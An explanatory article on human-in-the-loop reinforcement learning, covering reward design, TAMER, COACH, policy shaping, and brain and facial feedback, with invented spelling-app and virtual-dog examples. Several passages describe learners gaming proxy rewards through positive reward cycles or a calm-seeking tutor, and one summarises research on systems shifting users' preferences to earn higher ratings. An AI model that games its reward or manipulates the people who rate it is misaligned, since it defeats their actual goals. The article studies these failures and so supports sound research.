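# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: how feedback and signals from people shape adaptive systems, and where this fails

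## How a person enters the learning loop

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error while signals from people steer what it learns. The signal may be deliberate, such as a rating of a chatbot's answer, or come from a sensor, such as a wristband that measures sweat. Engineers have applied the idea to tutoring programs, phone apps that prompt exercise, powered prostheses, robots for children and chatbots. Many of these systems keep changing during use, so two people who start with the same product can end up with versions that behave differently.

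Robotics papers such as *UniIntervene++* (2026) and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) also use the phrase for supervisors who correct a robot or take over its controls during training. In these papers, though, the robot learns a task and does not adapt to the supervisor.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a spelling app shows a learner one word at a time, choosing each word from an easy list or a hard list. The learner wears a heart-rate sensor. (The app and its numbers are invented.) The app's choice of list is its *action*. The *state* is the information it has when it chooses, here whether the learner's heart rate is low or high. The app later receives a number, the *reward*, which is 1 if a quiz that day shows that the learner has picked up a new spelling and 0 if not. The *policy* is the rule the app uses to choose an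 action in each state.

Nobody tells the app which list was right, so it has to learn by trying both. Sometimes it has to pick the list that currently looks worse, in case the early results were a fluke. This is called *exploration*, and it can make a person's afternoon worse.

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, define it by five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The system tries to maximise the return,

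G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ near 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. The return that the system expects from a state s under its current policy is the state's value, V(s). The return it expects if it first takes a particular action a is Q(s, a). The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage* of that action: how much better it is than what the policy would do on average.

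The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. People fit this assumption poorly. A learner forty minutes into a session has changed since the first minute, even if their heart rate is the same, but an app that records only heart rate will treat both moments alike.

Here are the invented numbers for the app.

| Heart rate now | Word shown | Chance of a new spelling learned | Chance that heart rate is low next |
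|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Low | Hard | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| High | Easy | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| High | Hard | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Learners already know most of the easy words, so they learn little from them. They can learn a lot from hard words, but only when they aren't strained.

The simplest way to learn from this is a *contextual bandit*, which assumes that each choice affects only the immediate reward, not the next state. A bandit uses only the third column and learns to choose hard words at low heart rate and easy words at high heart rate. The full MDP also uses the last column. A hard word makes a high heart rate more likely at the next step, when the person learns less, so with γ = 0.9 the lead of hard words over easy ones at low heart rate shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.31. The policy is the same in this case, but it might differ if strained learners tended to close the app.

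The app has to adapt to the learner's strain, which it can't observe directly and must infer from heart rate. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) handles this by treating the true state as hidden and keeping a running estimate of it, called the belief state. Suppose the app starts with a 30% probability that the learner is strained, and the sensor reads high in 80% of strained moments and 30% of unstrained ones. After one high reading, Bayes' rule gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21), or about 53%. A second high reading raises the probability to about 75%, provided that the strain hasn't changed and the two readings err independently. The policy acts on the belief state instead of the raw reading.

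### The same reading as state and as reward

So far, heart rate has been part of the state and learning has been the reward. With the same sensor, changing one line of code can make heart rate the reward instead, so that the app receives 1 whenever heart rate is low after a word. Easy words then earn 0.9 on average and hard words 0.6, whatever the heart rate was before, so the app ends up always choosing easy words.

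Over a long run of 100 words, the learning-reward tutor produces about 48 new spellings and leaves the heart rate low about 69% of the time. The calm-reward tutor produces 20 new spellings and leaves the heart rate low 90% of the time. The calm-reward tutor does better by its own measure, and further training would not reveal a problem, because the optimisation is working. Low heart rate is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what matters, but here it tracks calm instead of learning.

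A reward based on a body signal can train a system to keep a person at a chosen level of anxiety rather than to avoid causing anxiety. Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2025), in *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that shows people virtual spiders, for eventual use in treating spider phobia by gradual exposure. It estimates anxiety on a scale from 0 to 10 from skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The reward is highest when the estimate matches a level that a therapist would set, and it falls as the estimate moves above or below that level. The state contains only the spider's six attributes, such as size, closeness and hairiness, which have 486 possible combinations. Each action changes one attribute by one step.

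The team compared this with a fixed-rule system on 22 volunteers, none of whom had the phobia. When the target was high anxiety, the learning system's mean squared error on skin conductance was 6.82, against 22.34 for the rules. The system was optimising skin conductance, so the volunteers' own distress ratings are a more independent check. The learning system also did better on those, with a mean squared error of about 891 against 1,538, but its typical miss was still roughly 30 points on a 100-point scale. The study did not test whether hitting an anxiety target helps anyone get over a fear of spiders.

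### Four places for a person

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that RL is fundamentally a human-in-the-loop method, even when the finished system runs alone. They identify human involvement in four phases: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. In development, a specialist decides what counts as a state, an action and a reward. The spelling app supports their argument, since its two tutors differ only in a decision someone made before any learner opened it. But the claim is broad enough to include a program that learns chess by playing against itself, so it doesn't separate systems that people only design from systems that keep adapting to their users. For the latter, it helps to ask where in the loop the user sits.

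A person can enter the learning loop by supplying the reward. They can press a button after each action, or a model trained on many people's judgements can supply the reward instead, as in the training of ChatGPT. The reward can also come from responses that people don't give deliberately. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) trained a reward function on people's pulse measurements and used it in a driving simulator, where it sped up learning and reduced collisions during training.

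A person's behaviour can also be part of the state. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes Oralytics, an app that decides twice a day whether to send a message encouraging toothbrushing. Its state includes how the user brushed the previous day, and its reward is how many seconds the user brushes next. Brushing is therefore both an input to the app's decisions and what the app tries to increase.

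A person can also advise and correct the system. Najar (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, reports that such teaching is commonly divided into advice, evaluative feedback and demonstration. Retzlaff and colleagues distinguish methods by mechanism: *reward shaping* turns the person's input into extra reward, while *policy shaping* alters the choice of action directly. If a teacher dislikes hard words at bedtime, reward shaping might give the spelling app a small penalty for choosing them, which a large enough reward for learning would outweigh. Policy shaping could instead remove hard words from the available actions after eight o'clock, so that the app could not choose them however large the reward.

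Finally, the person is the environment that the system acts on. When the system gives a learner a hard word to spell, it changes what they know, how strained they are and perhaps how they feel about spelling. In *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues sort the field into learning from feedback, learning from demonstration, shared control, querying a person and explainable RL. These categories cover the person as teacher, partner or audience, but none covers a person whom the system changes.

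A system's influence on a person matters most when that person also supplies the reward. Suppose a spelling app asks learners to rate each word. It can get higher ratings by picking better words, or by making learners so used to easy words that they mark down anything else. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process (MDP) to cover preferences that the system can change. It shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for shifting them in ways people may not want. The paper compares eight ways of defining good behaviour and finds that each either errs towards unwanted influence or is too averse to risk, which suggests there may be no straightforward fix.

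### Feedback about the system, readings of the person

*Explicit feedback* is a signal a person gives deliberately to judge or correct the system, such as a rating or a button press. *Implicit feedback* is a reaction, such as a frown, that the system treats as a judgement although the person did not intend it as one. A *human state signal* is a measurement of the person's condition, such as heart rate, effort or estimated knowledge.

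Other researchers classify feedback differently. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar split between feedback that people give consciously and feedback that is read indirectly, but call it rather broad. They model the person's knowledge or exhaustion separately, as part of the conditions under which feedback arises. Poole and Lee keep social cues such as facial expressions under "implicit" feedback and add a further category, "intrinsic" feedback, for biological signals.

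Sorting signals by type of sensor is difficult because one device can supply different kinds of signal. Poole and Lee themselves note that electrodes on the scalp can pick up a person's response to seeing an error, which is close to a verdict on what the system just did, but can also pick up fatigue, which is not. Heart rate is ambiguous in the same way. The spelling app's designer could treat a rise as a state signal, meaning that the learner is under strain, or as implicit feedback, meaning that the app chose a bad word. The second reading adds an assumption that the sensor data cannot confirm.

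The assumption may well be false. *Feedback noise* is any difference between the signal a system receives and the judgement or condition it is taken to represent, and heart rate has a lot of it. In the experiment in *Improving Challenge/Skill Ratio in a Multimodal Interface*, heart rate changed with the difficulty of a virtual task, but it also stayed high after an earlier, more strenuous level. A learner who has just run upstairs would therefore appear to find the first word a strain. *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* found that task demands had no significant effect on heart rate, and that heart rate fell when the experimenters offered a reward.

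Combining body signals with other information helps a good deal. *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* describes an arm-rehabilitation system that adjusted difficulty with about 60% accuracy using body signals alone. Adding task performance and movement data raised accuracy to 82–89%. This suggests that the spelling app should take into account the learner's spelling as well as their pulse.

The other failure is *over-adaptation*, in which the system fits one person's data or signals so closely, or so literally, that it serves the person worse. The calm-reward tutor over-adapts by taking low heart rate literally. The learning-reward tutor could also over-adapt, by fitting to a week when the learner had a cold and withholding hard words for the rest of the term.

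### What the designer has to settle

Designers of such a system must decide which signal to use, where it enters the loop, how fast the system updates, whether it learns from each person separately or from everyone together, how it explores, and what it does when the signal fails. The choice of signal depends partly on the data infrastructure. Trella and colleagues point out that delays between sensor, app and cloud storage can make a designer's preferred measure unavailable when the system must make a decision, so the designer has to use one that arrives reliably.

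Systems update at very different speeds. The spider system adjusts within a session of a few minutes, and Oralytics was designed to update weekly. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a health app that can send a notification when a participant visits a grocery store or restaurant, and records whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes. Such visits happen only a few times a week, so frequent updates would be based on a handful of events, most of them noise. The app's designers therefore update the delivery rules just twice, two and four months after a person joins.

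Learning from everyone together eases that shortage of data, but the resulting policy may fit nobody well. How much people differ therefore has to be measured in each case. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues grouped the spiders that had most frightened each participant into eight clusters, and found that people reacted mostly to spiders from their own cluster. With 22 participants, that is fewer than three per cluster on average, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Trella and colleagues recommend looking at the 25th percentile of users' average rewards as well as the mean, because a pooled policy can raise the mean while doing little for the people it suits least.

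The spider system in *Spiders Based on Anxiety* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2024) starts out knowing nothing about the person, so its first changes are random. It also picks a random change 5% of the time to explore. *pH-RL* (2021), a design for health apps, sends random messages for a week before its daily updates begin. Trella and colleagues give another reason to keep some randomness throughout: if no action ever has a probability of zero or one, researchers can use the data afterwards to work out what effect the messages had.

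Signals can fail, and systems need safeguards. The spider system stops automatically if a participant reaches maximum anxiety. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how Oralytics prepares a full schedule of messages for the 70-day study in advance, in case the phone does not fetch a new schedule. For later days, it uses the last known brushing score and assumes that the user has not opened the app, since that is the most likely reason for a missing update. The spelling app also needs a fallback for when the heart-rate sensor slips off. If heart rate is part of the state, the app can use a fixed mix of words with little harm. But if low heart rate is the reward and the software records a missing reading as zero beats per minute, the app will treat a loose sensor as perfect calm and learn to favour whatever words it was showing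 when the sensor slipped.

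## Training an agent with praise and criticism

The simplest explicit feedback a person can give a learning system is that what it just did was good or bad. In a typical experiment, a trainer watches an *agent*, a program that acts in a game or controls a robot, and presses one key to praise it and another to criticise it. The software turns the presses into numbers such as +1 and −1. These numbers are ambiguous, and researchers have built quite different algorithms on different guesses about what trainers mean by them.

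### Praise as reward

An ordinary RL algorithm that treats praise as reward can learn to collect praise without finishing the task. Suppose a trainer wants a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house, and gives +1 for each step towards the house and −0.5 for each step away. A step back followed by a step forward earns a net +0.5, and the dog can repeat the pair indefinitely, whereas walking through the door earns +1 once and ends the session.

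For a dog standing one step from the door, entering is worth 1. Pacing back and forth forever is worth (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 this is about 2.1, so a dog that maximises reward never goes in. Entering is worth more only if γ is below about 0.82, which means the dog discounts future rewards fairly heavily.

Researchers call this a *positive reward cycle*. The trainer can break it by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by scolding a step back at least as strongly as they praise a step forward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates a more general rule for programmers who add bonus rewards to speed up learning. The programmer gives every state a fixed score and rewards the agent with the discounted difference in score between one state and the next. The agent then loses by retreating what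 it gained by moving forward, and the best policy stays the same. People who give feedback by pressing keys don't calculate their rewards this way.

Most people create these cycles spontaneously. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues had 39 people train 24 virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each dog took a single step, and the participant responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. Thirty-six of the 39 gave feedback that contained a positive reward cycle. The researchers counted a loop that included punishment only if the participant had separately judged that a dog would prefer that mix of feedback to none. One six-step loop, up the path and back to the start through the garden, yielded +1.20 on average, on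 a scale where a shock was −1 and treats were +1.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. For example, an owner gives a dog a biscuit to tell it "that was right", and expects the dog to work out the rest. The bias towards communicating persisted in later experiments, where participants trained learners that did maximise reward and so had a chance to notice and fix any problem with their incentives. This suggests that people aren't just careless about incentives.

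Even as communication, the feedback varied between trainers. Fifteen participants graded the action, praising steps in the right direction and punishing the others. Another 16 graded the tile the dog landed on, so they praised any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. An algorithm that assumes only one of these approaches will misinterpret many trainers' feedback.

People also seem to interpret punishment as a message when they think about its effect on others. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one (*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*).

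### TAMER: predicting the trainer

If feedback is a comment on behaviour, an algorithm can learn to predict it. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) built a framework on this idea called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They assume that a trainer considers where an action leads before pressing a key. The agent therefore takes whichever action it predicts will bring the most immediate praise, without adding up future feedback, which amounts to setting γ to 0. On the path to the house, the dog predicts +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it goes forward at every tile and no longer cycles.

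At each time step, a TAMER agent goes through the same loop:

1. It reads any feedback that has arrived since the last step.
2. If the feedback is not zero, it compares the number with its model's prediction for the action it took, and adjusts the model to shrink the error.
3. It observes the new state, predicts the feedback for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

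The agent doesn't change its predictions when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching. It also doesn't need random exploration. If it keeps choosing a bad action, criticism lowers its prediction for that action until another action has the highest prediction. Going without random exploration works less well when there are good actions that the trainer doesn't know about.

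Timing is harder because people take at least 0.2 seconds to react, and in a fast task the agent has moved on by the time they press the key. Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press came exactly at the end of a time step, the latest action got no credit, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each.

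Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. A comparable learner without a trainer cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The best Tetris programs of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed at least 100 games before they started to improve, so the trainers' main contribution was faster early learning. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better on average than well-tuned RL agents for the first five attempts, after which the stronger RL agent caught up. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than that RL agent, so the trainer's skill matters.

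*Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to agents that use a neural network to process raw images from an Atari bowling game. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues report in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) that the trained agents played better than their trainers. This is plausible because it is easier to judge a throw than to make one.

### Policy shaping: allowing for mistakes

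TAMER has no explicit allowance for a trainer who presses the wrong key. *Policy shaping* does, because it treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is good. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, an algorithm called Advise, C is the probability that a verdict is correct. Δ is the number of "right" verdicts minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a particular state. The probability that the action is good is then

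P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For each action, the agent multiplies P by the probability its ordinary RL policy gives that action, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the trainer is right 80% of the time (C = 0.8) and the RL policy picks action A with probability 30% and action B with probability 70%. After two "right" verdicts for A and two "wrong" verdicts for B, the agent picks A about 87% of the time. If C is 0.5, the trainer is guessing, so P is 0.5 for every action and the verdicts have no effect.

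C accounts for random mistakes by the trainer, but not for a trainer who changes their mind, because old verdicts stay in the count. A trainer who praised an action ten times early on has to criticise it ten times before the evidence is neutral again.

### The same step, praised and scolded

Trainers do change their minds, and for good reason. Researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving any by the end of the fifth game. They might do this because they judge each action against what they have come to expect of the agent, or they might be tired.

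In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment whose results fatigue can't explain. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved a slider from −50, for severe punishment, to 50, for generous reward, with "do nothing" at zero.

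The researchers had scripted all three rounds, so the dogs didn't learn anything. In the first two, the dog behaved as the participant expected. In the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared participants' responses to the first step of that third round, which was identical for everyone.

On average, participants praised this step when it improved on the behavior they had already watched and criticized it when it did not. The mean response was 9.8 (median 24) among those who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 (median −23.5) among those who had watched an alright dog, and −10.8 (median −18) among those who had watched a good dog. Responses varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 20 to 25 points, but the bad-dog group differed clearly from each of the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other.

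Feedback of this kind is *policy-dependent*, meaning it depends on what the agent usually does as well as on what it just did. This is a problem for TAMER, whose model assigns one number to each action in each state. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards over time, so they chose a model that keeps updating, but it still lags behind a trainer whose standards keep changing.

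### COACH: feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback on an action resembles its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse the action is than what the agent currently tends to do. For example, the table gives the advantages of three actions with values 1, 2 and 3 for agents with different habits.

| What the agent usually does | V | Worst action (1) | Middle action (2) | Best action (3) |
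|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Takes each equally often | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Takes the best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action earns +1 if the agent usually does worse and −1 if it usually does better. Praise also tapers off under this calculation, because the best action earns 0 once the agent always takes it.

The dog experiment supports this only in part. If feedback were exactly the advantage, a dog that always took the detour should have earned about zero for taking it again, and a usually good dog that misbehaved should have earned the harshest response. Instead, the habitual detour got the lowest mean feedback of the three. Perhaps participants were losing patience with a dog that hadn't improved. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the policy, but not that it equals the advantage.

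The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Ordinary actor-critic algorithms have two parts: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH drops the critic and uses the trainer's feedback in its place. After an action a in state s and feedback f, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

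Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction to shift θ to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the shift. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the probability stops common actions from becoming more likely just because they are chosen more often. For a simple policy with two equally likely actions and α = 0.4, a single +1 raises the chosen action's probability from 50% to about 60%, and a single −1 lowers it to about 40%.

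If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates lead to a policy that no small change would improve. The result also holds if the trainer is too generous by the same amount to every action in a given state. But the trainer would have to look inside the agent to compute the true advantage, and in practice can only estimate the agent's policy by watching it.

The real-time version has two further parts. One is a fixed delay, which matches each press to the action the agent took d steps earlier. Reactions typically lag by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so no single value of d is right every time. The other is an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions that fades with age:

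e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The update then becomes Δθ = α · f · e, so one press adjusts a series of recent actions, with older ones counting for less. A larger factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes the record fade more slowly.

### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to give feedback of −1, +1 or +4. They set the delay d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, which is at the short end of the range for human reactions, and used the trace to account for slower ones. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved in about 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so halving took almost four minutes, and a +4 therefore rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session.

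The robot learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball: following it, hiding from it, and keeping it at a middle distance. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away, then did the same with a cylinder, and the robot went back and forth between the two. For the fifth, the trainer used a method from animal training, luring the robot to the cylinder with the ball and then giving feedback of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the lure.

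With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the other two. It also tended to lose old behaviours as it learned new ones, so the researchers built a test to find out why. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying still, and it moved forward.

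TAMER treats a reward as a measurement of how good an action is. For example, suppose rapid rewards have led the model to predict 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A single +1 for staying then lowers the prediction for staying, possibly below 3, so the agent would move even though it was praised for staying. This can't happen in COACH, because any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The difference matters for ordinary trainers too, because people who taper their praise give TAMER smaller and smaller rewards for behaviour they are still happy with.

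The robot comparison was small, though. The only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. TAMER's failure with the lure was predictable, because the version in the comparison spread credit over less than a second.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combined COACH with a neural network so that an agent could learn from raw images in Minecraft. The agent learned to walk to a gold block, and to patrol the edge of a room, in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 key presses from its trainer. Most of the presses were criticism early in training, and they tapered off as the agent improved. Deep TAMER needed more feedback before its behaviour changed at all, and in some runs it lost what it had learned and never recovered. Two of the inventors again served as the trainers.

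Because it receives so little feedback, the Minecraft agent stores past episodes and learns from them repeatedly. The algorithm corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take each action, but it cannot correct the trainer's feedback. Praise for a clumsy early improvement therefore stays in memory as praise, even when the trainer would now criticise the same behaviour.

### Which kinds of feedback each algorithm can use

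Trainers don't say which kind of feedback they are giving. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) therefore examined how COACH performs with three kinds: the immediate reward of each step, a simple 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left is better than going right only when γ is above 0.6, but COACH always goes left.

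Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the session began, and no longer lets the trace fade. They proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. They also compared it with Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm that treats feedback as reward.

| Algorithm | Immediate reward | Correct or incorrect | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |
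| Original COACH | May settle on a poor policy | May settle on a poor policy | Should converge |
| TAMER | Fails | Works, with enough exploration | Unclear |
| Q-learning | Converges | Converges | Unproved, but worked in a simulation |

The proofs assume consistent trainers, and the one for correct-or-incorrect feedback also assumes that the task never ends, so an agent that always acts correctly earns 1 at every step. If the session ends at the goal, the positive reward cycle returns. With γ = 0.9, a dog at the door earns 1 in total discounted reward for entering and about 4.7 for pacing back and forth endlessly. The guarantee therefore suits continuing tasks, such as patrolling a room, better than tasks that end at a goal, such as reaching a house.

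Advantage feedback is difficult for Q-learning because the feedback and the policy each change in response to the other. Shah and colleagues suspect that slowing the learning rate in the right way would steady the process, but they left the question open. More broadly, Bahrpeyma's review of methods whose rewards change during training describes the relationship between a learner's speed of adaptation and its stability as unresolved.

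Differences between trainers add to the difficulty. Some mostly praise, some mostly punish and some hardly respond, and Zhang and colleagues report that experience with training pets affects which of these a trainer does. The meaning of silence also varies. In one experiment they describe, the researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them that the agent would take it as approval, or as disapproval. An agent that misinterprets silence would have noisy feedback even with a perfectly attentive trainer.

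### Better signals, and checking that they helped

One response to this ambiguity is to collect more informative feedback. Chatbot developers ask people to compare two replies, and other researchers have tried to read approval from faces and brain activity. A simpler option is to let the trainer say which way to go. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on corrections such as "more to the left". The model learns to predict the direction and size of the correction and adjusts the agent's proposed actions accordingly, so it can supply corrections in new situations without the trainer.

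In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 such corrections cut the training needed by about a third. Achieving the same reduction with good-or-bad scores took five times as many labels. In a navigation task for a four-legged robot, it took almost ten times as many scores as corrections. However, the labels in these comparisons came from a program that always had access to the right direction. Schiavi and colleagues did use feedback from a person to train a navigation policy for a real robot. This shows that the method can work with human feedback, but not that the savings would be as large.

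Whatever kind of feedback trainers give, they need a way to tell whether it helped. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people and a simple grid game in which an agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The system then picked, from a small set of ready-made policies, the one that best matched the corrections so far. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

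A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically. In this group, the new policy did better 74% of the time on the board where the user had given feedback, but only 65% of the time across a set of 18 boards. Some updates therefore fitted that board but not the game as a whole, a small-scale case of over-adaptation.

People had trouble spotting the bad updates. When an update made the agent worse across the 18 boards, participants who saw both policies on the original board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance, even though the researchers had explicitly warned them that updates could do harm. Another group, who saw the two policies on a board where their scores differed most, chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Yet participants found the original board more helpful for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent, so a designer who asked users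 which display they preferred would probably choose the worse one.

The better display shows the board where the two policies differ most in score. Solomon and colleagues found that board using the game's true scoring rule, which they had also given to the participants, but a system that is still learning what its user wants has no such rule. It could look for situations where the old and new policies act differently, but the study did not test whether that would help people as much.

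## Brain and facial signals as feedback, and how much error a learner tolerates

Pressing a key after every action takes attention, and some people cannot press keys or speak. Researchers have tried to read approval and disapproval from brain signals and facial expressions, so that a person can teach a robot by watching it. These signals are much harder to read than a key press, so the learner must cope with feedback that is often wrong.

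The argument about access applies mainly to brain signals. A system that reads faces or tone of voice still needs a user who can move or speak, as Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) point out in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. Poole and Lee see another advantage in brain feedback, since people can give it while doing something else, even steering the robot. A demonstration could then include a record of when the demonstrator noticed a mistake.

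This feedback still takes effort, because someone has to train the decoder. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) fitted participants with 64 electrodes and had them watch a robot make right and wrong moves. This took 24 minutes with a simulated robot and 48 with a real one, before the participants could teach the robot anything.

### Electrical signals of error

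An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. When a person notices a mistake, the voltage typically dips after 80 to 300 milliseconds and peaks after 200 to 500, a pattern called an *error-related potential*. It is involuntary, and it appears whether people make the mistake themselves or watch a machine make it. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed a decade of evidence that a decoder can detect this signal from a single event, without averaging over many. Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, used the signal to teach movements to three neuroprostheses.

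The decoder usually outputs either "error" or "no error". Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 articles and found average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. All the experiments took place in laboratories, and in most of them the researchers programmed the robot to make errors in 20% to 35% of trials.

Kim's team did better than most. Participants made hand gestures, and a robot arm had to learn which movement each gesture meant. It used a contextual bandit that received a reward of 0 when the decoder detected an error signal and 1 when it didn't. The decoder's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on wrong actions and on right ones, was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. Over the whole session, the simulated arm chose correctly 89% of the time and the real arm 92%. But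 both had a head start, because the researchers had first given the algorithm a few examples of each gesture with perfect feedback.

Error detection also varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. With the real arm, the decoder caught every error for five of the seven participants, but only three of six errors for one of the remaining two and four of seven for the other.

### Blood flow

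Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood flow rather than voltage. A headband shines infrared light into the front of the brain and detects changes in blood oxygen. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG and locates brain activity more precisely, but its signal lags by five to seven seconds, and a robot may take dozens of actions in that time.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games (*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, 2025). They trained some decoders to sort performance into two or three grades, and others to estimate how far an action was from a good one. They scored the grading decoders by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of actual cases detected. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33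 with three.

| Robot task | Two grades | Three grades | Two grades, new person | Two grades, new person after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Steering | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The first two columns of scores come from people whose data helped train the decoder. For a new person, the decoder barely beat guessing, and calibrating it with a fifth of that person's data recovered only a little of the lost performance. A product that worked for new users without calibration would therefore need a much better decoder.

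### Faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers tied the viewers' pay to the taxi's score so that they would care how it did. They told the viewers only that they were recording reactions for research, so the viewers weren't deliberately using their expressions to teach the taxi.

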